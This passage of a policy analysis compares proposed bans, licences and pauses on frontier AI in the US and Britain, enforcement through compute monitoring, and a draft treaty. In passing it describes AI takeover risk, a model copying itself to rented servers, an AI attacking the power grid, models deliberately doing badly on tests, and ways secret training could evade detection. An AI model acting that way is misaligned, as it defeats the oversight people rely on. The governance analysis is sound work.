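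Casar's narrower bill has a larger gap, because it would not stop human researchers from building a superintelligence themselves with more chips and better ideas. A legislator who thinks automated research is the most likely route may accept that gap to get a bill that can pass. But one who expects companies to get there by building bigger models would need the broader ban, or a licensing system that covers large training runs.

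## Licences, pauses and powers governments already hold

A ban has to define in advance which training runs are criminal. A licensing system lets an official decide case by case, and a pause allows time, usually to write the rules that a licence would need. Governments already have some of these powers. In June 2026, without any new law, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

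### How approval works for reactors and medicines

A company that builds an American nuclear plant by the traditional route needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds the reactor and an operating licence before it loads fuel. Both times, the company has to show that the plant will be safe, and the commission's engineers check its analysis for flaws. Much of the analysis is numerical. Pumps and valves fail at known rates, so engineers can estimate how often several would fail together. The commission's benchmark is damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Once the plant is running, the commission's inspectors work on the site.

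A drug company must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for the first human trial and then wait 30 days. If the FDA does not object, the trial can start, typically with a few dozen volunteers. To sell the drug, the company needs the FDA's express approval and must show through controlled trials that the drug is safe and works.

If the FDA does not respond to an application, a company may start a small trial but may not sell the drug. Under a 1938 law, a company could also sell a new drug if the agency did nothing for 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress made companies wait for approval. An AI licence should require express approval before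 training as well as before release, because a model can do damage inside a company that has not sold it.

### What the Senate bills would have officials approve

The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, has two stages, like the reactor rules. Developers would submit their plans before development and obtain clearance before release. The approving body would be a new cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

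The first decision would be harder than it is for a reactor, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do. An official reading a plan could check the amount of compute, the tests the company will run during training and how its previous model behaved. A sensible first licence would therefore let the company train up to a stated point, then require it to stop and show its results before going on.

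The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, resembles licensing, except that nobody could refuse a developer permission to deploy. Under the text Congress published, developers could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if they took part in the Department of Energy's testing programme. They would also have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Those that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The minimum fine for one day equals the most that California can charge for a violation of its law.

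But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests. The department tests the model, reports the risks to the company and recommends ways to contain them. As long as the company had cooperated, it could then release the model immediately, even if the results were terrible.

The bill also gives the department 90 days to set up the programme but sets no separate start date for the duty to participate. Read literally, the bill would bar anyone from deploying a model above the threshold until the programme existed. A court would probably avoid that result, but adding a start date for the duty would remove the doubt.

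An author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regretted that it required no disclosure before training or internal use. The department could arguably ask for documents before training, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". However, the bill covers a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a company would argue that an unfinished model does not qualify.

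Real licensing might come later, since the permanent plan due within 360 days must recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. The plan must also outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The department would update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The department may propose nationalisation, among other options. A government that owned the laboratories could stop a training run by instructing its own staff, without having to prove anything in court, but it would also be judging its own work.

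### What evidence could justify a licence

Regulators have no data on frontier models equivalent to the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes in some detail what they might use instead. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company's operations over the coming period would lead to catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and set a limit.

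The group's example shows how far this is from reactor safety. The group supposes that development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut this to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. That would mean allowing each of three frontier companies a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. If the three risks were independent, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30 per cent a year. For comparison, the group cites American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

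These percentages are illustrations, and many experts would put the danger far lower. But a more optimistic assessor would still have to support that view with evidence, including tests for dangerous abilities and checks that the model was not deliberately doing badly on them. The company would also need contingency plans, such as one for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and would have to convince the assessors that its managers would follow them.

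Because the science is so weak, the effect of a licensing law depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the company must prove that its model is safe, as a reactor builder must, an honest regulator might refuse every application, and the licence would amount to a ban. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, it would have to approve nearly every application. A statute that only tells an agency to "ensure safety" lets whoever runs the agency decide who bears that burden.

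The AI Futures Project called risk limits its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that companies would pressure the assessors and that bias in their judgments would be hard to prove. By December it was arguing against relying on risk limits yet. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. It still thought the government should be able to block a dangerous model, because the alternative was to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

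### What would end a pause

A pause avoids the problem of evidence for a while, but a drafter has to decide what ends it.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 | Development of models that take 10^25 operations or more | A new federal regulator has rules and a review process |
| S. 4214 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Congress passes one or more laws that meet the bill's conditions and expressly lift the halt |
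| AI Futures Project's stopgap | All training of frontier models | The government has a longer-term system ready |
| Dario Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new, much stronger model in AI research | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency decides |

The table's entry for S. 5493 follows the summary by Sanders and Casar, but MeriTalk reported that the pause would last until Congress itself established safety rules. If the regulator decides when the pause ends, a president who dislikes it could end it quickly by appointing someone to write minimal rules. A pause that only Congress can end could go on for years if the two chambers cannot agree.

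Even a willing regulator would be slow. Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, take public comments and respond to them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project site estimated that this takes 12 to 24 months, not counting lawsuits. Another replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 2001 attacks. Statutes can pass that quickly, but a new department would still have to hire people who understood frontier models.

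Sanders's data-centre bill, S. 4214, sets a longer list of conditions. The text published by the U.S. Senate requires a law under which federal officials approve AI products as "safe and effective", a phrase from medicines law, before release. That law or others must also share AI's economic gains with workers, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, let local communities reject them, and guarantee union jobs there. A senator concerned only with superintelligence might therefore find the pause caught up in a dispute about wages.

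To stop companies from escaping the halt by building abroad, the same bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Read literally, the ban would cover Britain, which would need rules on data-centre jobs and subsidies before it could buy those chips from the United States.

Under the AI Futures Project's stopgap, the government would order companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would keep their revenue, and people could keep using their AI assistants. Auditors inside the companies would check how the computing power was used. A company could prepare by stockpiling training data before the pause began, and its engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

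After the stopgap, the group would let some training resume. Companies might have to give 70 per cent of their computing power to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Because safety research is hard to tell from ordinary research, companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code produced with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its products would then be paying for research that its competitors could use for free.

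The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted alone. An American pause without an agreement with China would therefore last only a limited time.

### Amodei's waiting period

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies in September to slow development, and that other major developers supported him.

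Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that safe development is possible. His plan would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies.

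The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. This would fill the largest gap in the California and New York laws, which give no official the power to stop a training run.

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

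A drafter would have to specify when the waiting period starts, since companies go on adjusting a model for months. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) proposed that the company file a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. Any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so the changed version would need a new wait. If a laboratory filed a version on 1 March under a 60-day rule, its researchers could test that version at once but not put it to work until 30 April. The auditor could release a version early to deal with an emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage.

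The laboratory could file another version every week. After the first 60 days, it would always have a model to work with, about two months behind its best. This reduces the burden on the laboratory but also limits how much extra time the rule provides.

### How much time the waits would buy

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

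The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might unfold as AI systems take over AI research. The group simulated the delay under a wide range of assumptions and took the median result. The simulation paused only the initial training, while Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Even so, a single six-week delay could hardly postpone anything by much more than six weeks, whereas a waiting period applies again to each new model.

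Two estimates of the delays that waiting periods would cause use the group's model. Lifland gave median delays to two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculated the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
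| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait are generous, since they assume it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The exact number of days in any of the estimates deserves little confidence, because they all depend on the forecasters' judgments about how fast automated research will go. The group's members also disagree about when AI will fully automate programming, with median guesses from 2027 to 2030.

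Gould and Bostock compared their result with Amodei's hope, in his September essay, that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Four months is well short of that. They say this is because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared them to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

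Amodei's plan would let an agency lengthen the wait, and the AI Futures Project has suggested nine months. A longer wait would require auditors and a legal definition of when a model is finished, and a legislature that passed the 60-day version would at least have both.

A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would put both ideas into state law. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research from April 2027. It would also impose a waiting period that starts from the last change to a model's weights. Only developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations would be covered. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

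### The order that took two models offline

American officials have already shown they can restrict a frontier model in an afternoon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it took both models offline for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

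The government was concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic had let officials examine the new model before release and had worked with them on its risks. Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

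The department relied on export control law, which lets it tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The 2018 act exempts most such decisions from the ordinary procedures for making and challenging federal rules, so the department can act very quickly.

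Commentators disagree about whether it covers a model like Fable. The letter required a licence for the models themselves, but Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted that the department's export bureau does not treat potential access alone as a release of technology. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible". Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, two lawyers quoted by the Cato Institute, thought the export rules were far better suited to one-off transfers of information between known parties than to AI systems answering strangers worldwide.

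Export law is more clearly limited by its focus on foreigners. The June order affected American customers only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign ones. A company that checked its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans, and export controls could not stop it from training a superintelligence in the United States with American staff.

### Two older American powers

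The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, allocate materials and facilities, and collect information about an industry. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used this last power to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could probably reinstate the reporting requirement.

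Using the act to stop a training run would be much bolder. In theory, the president could allocate a company's data centres to defence work and leave it no chips for training. But Congress wrote the act to increase factory production, as the reader on the AI Futures Project site pointed out, and a court might not accept its use to reduce production. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

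The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block financial and commercial dealings after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, and the dealings must involve some foreign interest, so the act is poorly suited to stopping an American company from endangering Americans. A president could use it to keep a hostile state's money out of an American laboratory or to restrict foreign customers' access to American cloud computing.

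The Supreme Court also read this act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three that the president's power under the act to "regulate" imports did not authorise his tariffs. A president who relied on the same wording to license AI research could expect a similar challenge.

### What British ministers could do now

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind a deal that gives somebody control of a sensitive company or asset. Buyers must notify the government of most such deals in AI. Ministers could stop a foreign company from buying a British AI laboratory, but if the laboratory's ownership doesn't change, the act gives them no power over which models it trains.

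British export controls can restrict sending a model's weights abroad but, like the American ones, do not touch work that stays in the country.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. When an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as the loss of electricity or communications, ministers can make regulations that prohibit activities and allow property to be seized or destroyed. Ministers could use these powers to shut down a data centre. But the emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and existing law must be inadequate to deal with it. The regulations lapse after seven days if Parliament has not approved them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months.

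These powers might help against an AI system that had already escaped control and was attacking the power grid, provided people could still shut it down. They would be of little use against a laboratory quietly training something dangerous, because ministers would have to show that an emergency was about to occur. This explains much of the appeal of Sobel's kill-switch amendment and of the "power to stop" that the Commons committee found missing.

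### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, often by keeping out their competitors. Amodei's plan raises this suspicion because he runs a company that could easily afford to comply. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

The suspicion is partly fair, because hosting evaluators and preparing risk assessments would cost a small developer a larger share of its income, and a rule that slows every developer equally helps the leader stay ahead. Investors did not seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), though share prices move for many reasons.

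The charge that regulation protects established companies is weaker against a rule that only the largest companies have to follow. No start-up would meet California's proposed threshold of $1 billion in research spending until it had become a very large company. A licence that every developer needed would protect established companies far more.

David Karpf, a longtime critic of the technology industry, objected that Amodei's moral concerns and commercial interests cannot be aligned. He observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He wrote that bank inspectors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank severely, whereas Anthropic had invited its monitors in. This is an argument for compulsory rules. Amodei's later plan partly meets it by legally requiring access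 for evaluators and letting the government block models, but the plan would still need penalties large enough to influence companies.

An agency can also be compromised from the start if its duties conflict. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it in 1974 because of this conflict, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Much of the rest ended up in the Department of Energy, which develops and uses AI in its own laboratories. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give that department the job of testing AI. The department has the supercomputers and experience handling secrets, but it would be better to give any later power to refuse a licence to a separate safety regulator.

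Officials might also use a licence to punish a company they dislike. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the export order issued four months later as, in effect, compulsory approval, applied to a disfavoured company without published criteria. Outsiders could not check the officials' motives because the department did not publish its letter.

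The AI Futures Project argued that a uniform cap on research computing is harder to abuse because it applies to every frontier company and auditors can measure it. A licensing law can provide some of the same protection by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Amodei has asked for "a well-defined administrative process" for the same reason. How much discretion Congress may give an agency is a separate constitutional question.

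### Whether approval would legitimise dangerous work

Many people who want superintelligence banned distrust licensing because a licensed company could tell its staff, its investors and later a court that the government had approved the work. Officials who had signed the approval would also find it awkward to admit a mistake.

A statute can settle whether a regulator's approval shields a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval protected the maker of a heart catheter from an injured patient's lawsuit, because the statute on medical devices overrode state claims. A year later it let a musician who had lost an arm sue the maker of an approved drug, because the law on medicines contained no such clause. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable even when they comply with the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An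 AI statute should include an express clause to that effect.

Public reassurance is harder to prevent. S. 5493 tries to limit it by banning superintelligence and licensing only weaker systems. But an approved system might help its developer build a stronger one, so a series of approvals could bring a company close to the prohibited system. The department would need to consider both what each model could do and what it could help to build.

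Although the testing programme would not prevent superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's author accepted it because it would give the government the technical staff and information it needs to act later. Someone who wants a ban can reasonably accept such a programme if the agency can reject a model. Under S. 2938 it could not, and companies might advertise that their models had been through federal testing without mentioning the results.

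## How a ban would be policed, at home and across borders

To enforce a ban, a licence or a pause, officials have to find out what companies are doing with their chips. ControlAI's draft for Sobel has the most detailed enforcement rules of any of the bills. It puts the Home Secretary in charge and lets them delegate the work to another public authority. Sanders and Casar's summary of S. 5493 is much vaguer. Their new department would monitor frontier AI "at all stages of the lifecycle".

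### Finding out who uses the computing power

Under section 12 of the British draft, the Home Secretary can designate companies that supply or control computing power for AI, starting with those that have a large share of the national supply. A designated company must keep a list of its customers that shows how much computing power each one gets and, as far as the company knows, what they use it for. Officials can ask for the list at any time. The company must also regularly report its total capacity and the share that goes to each large customer.

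Every provider, designated or not, must report any customer it knows or suspects is using its chips to commit an offence, much as banks must report suspected money laundering. Cloud companies usually can't see what their customers are computing, so they would have to rely on outward signs, such as thousands of linked chips running at full power for weeks. The Home Secretary must publish guidance on what to look for.

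A laboratory that owns its chips has no customers to list, so it would have to report its total capacity but not how it uses it. The test for a large customer, which is a share of the provider's capacity, would also work better as a fixed amount of computing power. If ministers set the share at 1 per cent, a provider with 200,000 chips would not have to name a customer renting 1,900 of them in its returns, while a provider with 1,500 chips would have to name one renting 20.

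### Precautions during training

Section 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against models getting materially better at the four precursor skills, which include hacking. Developers would have to filter dangerous material out of their training data, avoid rewarding models for using these skills, and manage other abilities that tend to bring these skills with them.

To limit hacking skill, a developer could remove working attack code from its data and ensure that no training exercise rewards the model for breaking into a server. Related abilities are much harder to manage. Hacking skill tends to rise with programming skill, so a strict regulation could hold back ordinary coding assistants. However, the draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk that its work will improve one of the skills.

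Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a written assessment of the threats, of how each precaution would reduce them, and of why the rules go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary must then review the assessment at least every six months. A company that thought a rule excessive could also test it against the government's reasoning.

A developer that ignores the precautions without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, but the draft attaches the fine to the wrong subsection. Several other cross-references are wrong.

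| Where | What the draft refers to | What ControlAI probably meant | Effect if read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 20, fines | Section 13(7), the minister's duty to review the assessment | Section 13(9), the offence | No fine for ignoring the precautions |
| Sections 18 and 25, penalties and inspections | Section 14(1) | Section 14, which has no subsections | Doubt about how to punish or inspect automated AI research |
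| Section 24, whistle-blowing | Immunity under "this Part", which is Part 4 | Immunity under the whole act | No immunity for the main offences, in Parts 2 and 3 |
| Section 25, inspections | Section 12(9), a power to make regulations | Section 12(10), the duty to report suspicions | No routine inspections of undesignated providers |
| Section 34, emergency plans | A definition in section 36 | The definition in section 35 | None in practice |

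A committee could correct all of these in an afternoon. A court could correct an obvious mistake that the committee missed, but judges are less willing to do so when the correction would expose somebody to punishment.

### Help from insiders

The draft has two schemes to encourage people to come forward with information that inspectors would not find by themselves. Section 23 requires reduced liability for anyone who materially helps investigate someone else's offence before becoming a suspect. Competition authorities break up price-fixing cartels in a similar way, by offering leniency to the first member to confess. The tactic should work well in a laboratory, because the draft can treat employees as having committed the company's offence, which would give each of them a reason to speak before a colleague did.

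Section 24 requires anonymous reporting channels and makes it a crime to retaliate against a whistle-blower. But the immunity for whistle-blowers mistakenly covers only offences in "this Part". A researcher who reported her employer's secret programme of automated research might still be prosecuted for her own work on it, because that offence is in Part 3. Changing "this Part" to "this Act" would protect her.

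### Inspections and orders to stop

Under section 25, inspectors can visit without a warrant any company that has monitoring duties, or any business premises if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences. They can copy records, demand explanations and test the company's models themselves. The draft does not let them force a door, so a company could refuse entry to gain time to delete evidence. But whoever was responsible for the refusal would risk up to two years in prison, and a preservation notice under section 27 can forbid the deletion in advance.

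Inspectors can bar a company from watching their tests or keeping the results, since a company that knew the questions could train its next model to answer them. At trial, though, a company charged because of a test result would need to see how the inspectors got it, and the draft doesn't provide for that.

The Home Secretary could then order work to stop in two ways.

| | Suspension notice (section 26) | Emergency direction (section 29) |
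|---|---|---|
| When available | The person has broken the act or is likely to, and the work could materially contribute to a superintelligence | A model's precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security |
| Must someone have broken the law? | No, if a breach is likely | No |
| Longest period | No limit | Six months, renewable |
| Role of Parliament | None | Receives reasons for each renewal |

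The less urgent order therefore has the weaker safeguards. A Home Secretary who wanted to avoid Parliament could issue a suspension notice for five years, so the drafter should give both orders the same six-month limit. Neither section gives a right of appeal. A company could still seek judicial review, but the judge would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, and would be unlikely to decide whether the model was dangerous.

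These orders would give Britain most of the "power to stop" that the Commons committee found missing. But the Home Secretary can give an emergency direction only to the person who developed or operates the dangerous system, and a suspension notice only to someone who has broken the act or is likely to. If an American model copied itself to rented servers in Slough, the owner of the data centre might fall into neither group. Sobel's kill-switch amendment would cover that case because it is aimed at data centres, and so would adding the word "hosts" to section 29.

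### How many chips a secret project needs

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips for so long. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is about 400 trillion useful operations, or 4 × 10^14. The time needed for a training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 such chips is therefore

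10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

Training takes about 29 days with 100,000 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how easily governments could find data centres of different sizes. The table compares these estimates with the training times.

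| Chips | How easy to find | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 289 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 79 years | 289 days |

An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 200,000 British homes use on average. An electricity company would notice that demand, and a satellite that measures heat would detect the site. A secret project to reach 10^26 operations would need either a site large enough that intelligence agencies could probably find it or several years at a smaller one. A project that needed only 10^24 operations could fit in a building that wouldn't attract attention.

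### What a search for data centres would miss

As training methods improve, dangerous projects can increasingly fit in the smaller buildings. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. If that continued for four years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 1.2 × 10^24. A thousand chips could do that in 36 days. The number could also drop suddenly. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

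A developer could also spread a training run across many sites. Ordinary training needs fast connections between chips, so the chips are kept in one place, but newer methods let distant groups of chips work separately and exchange results less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting limit. Section 12 of the British draft would help against the simplest version, because every designated provider reports to the same minister, who could add up a customer's use across providers. It would help less if the customer used a different company name with each provider or rented some of the chips abroad.

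It is still unclear how well distributed training works at the largest scale. If it keeps improving, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The study also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks controlling AI computing in general is unrealistic because it would mean controlling all distributed computing. But a government can make a secret project slower, more expensive and more likely to leak without finding every chip.

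Automated AI research may be the hardest activity to detect, because it can run on models that already exist. An inspector who finds 5,000 chips running a finished model can't easily tell whether the model is answering customers or designing its successor. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), many small groups of chips could together match one large deployment while each stayed too small to notice.

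Scher and colleagues suggested in 2025 that inspectors could require slow cables in data centres that only serve customers, because chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one. This would hinder training but would not stop a finished model from doing research. At the time, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, so inspectors would now have to watch what finished models do as well as look for new ones.

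The researchers themselves are easier to track. The team estimated that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A government could interview many of them and notice when several disappeared from public view at once. Research on existing models leaves few physical traces, so an employee who speaks up may be the only warning. This makes the mistake in section 24 the most important one to correct.

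### Moving the work abroad

Under section 38, the British draft applies only to activity for which a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom.

Suppose a laboratory has 300 researchers in London and rents its chips in Norway. The ban still applies, because much of the technical work happens in London. It also applies to an American company that trains a model on chips in Wales. If the laboratory also moves its researchers to California and keeps only a head office in London, the prosecution could argue that the head office does a substantial part of the organisational work by approving budgets and objectives. If the laboratory moves those decisions abroad too, the ban no longer applies to it.

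A company would therefore have to move its staff as well as its computing, and some researchers would refuse to go. But the large AI companies already have offices in several countries. A British ban would probably push frontier work out of Britain within a year or two without stopping much of it, and Britain would be no safer from a superintelligence built in California. Section 34 partly allows for this by requiring plans for the armed forces, intelligence services and police in case someone builds a superintelligence abroad, and a rehearsal every six months.

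Sobel's supporters see the ban as a step towards a treaty, and a country that asks others to stop is more persuasive if it has stopped itself. Whether that influence is worth losing British research depends on how likely a treaty is.

Relocation is a weaker objection to an American ban because the United States has more influence over where the chips go. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Sanders and Casar want to use export controls to stop superintelligence being built elsewhere, and Sanders's data-centre bill would withhold chips from countries without comparable laws. China is harder to pressure this way because it is building its own supply chain.

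### The race with China

The most common objection to an American ban is that China would carry on and take the lead. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year.

Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international deal, as Roll Call reported. He also said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulating AI companies, but it doesn't answer the objection about China.

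Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so one built in America would be as dangerous to Americans as one built in China, and America would gain nothing by winning the race. The main disagreement is over whether the builder could stay in control. Someone who puts the chance of that at 90 per cent might still prefer to race if Chinese dominance seemed bad enough, but someone who puts it at 10 per cent would not, whoever was ahead.

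The race argument is strong against a permanent US-only ban, at least for people who expect the winner to stay in control. It is weaker against a treaty, because China would have to stop too. It also assumes that Chinese leaders want superintelligence enough to keep pursuing it after the United States stops, which nobody has tested.

A bill could delay an American ban until China accepted a similar one, but that would give Beijing a veto over an American safety law. The delay could also be long. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear weapons on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and an American lead of six to twelve months would be gone long before talks of that length ended. As a safer compromise, Congress could set a date for the ban and keep the power to postpone it if talks were going badly.

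### What the treaty clauses require

Both national bans direct the government to seek an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team has drafted one with fifteen articles.

| | S. 5493 | British draft | Institute's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | The new department works with the State Department to pursue a ban | The Home Secretary must seek a worldwide ban | Members ban training runs above 10^24 operations and approve those above 10^22 in advance |
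| Checking compliance | Not covered in the sponsors' summary | Enough inspection for "a reasonable degree of assurance" | Chip registers, continuous monitoring of data centres, access to suspected sites within 24 hours |
| Countries that stay out | Export controls | Measures to persuade them to join | No AI chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

A government can easily satisfy a duty to seek an agreement without reaching one. The British draft makes the duty harder to ignore by requiring a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and an annual report to Parliament on the negotiations. The first report must set out the government's aims. The draft gives this work to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Office normally leads on treaties. It also requires talks with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada,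 Australia and New Zealand), but lets the minister decide whether to talk to China.

The institute's agreement would be far stricter than either bill. Its limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause begins, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the institute's limit by mid-2025. People could still use those models but could not train them much further. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The team estimates that 16 H100s using fast, low-precision arithmetic at half their maximum speed would take two years to reach the limit.

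Under the agreement, members also don't have to prove that a developer was building a superintelligence. If the developer exceeds the limits without permission, members must assume that this was the aim. A criminal court would find that presumption hard to accept, but governments deciding whether to impose sanctions don't need the same standard of proof.

The inspection system in the institute's draft agreement has a serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The institute's draft lets the two countries gather their own intelligence, but if China refused an inspection,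 the United States would have few options except sanctions and the use of force.

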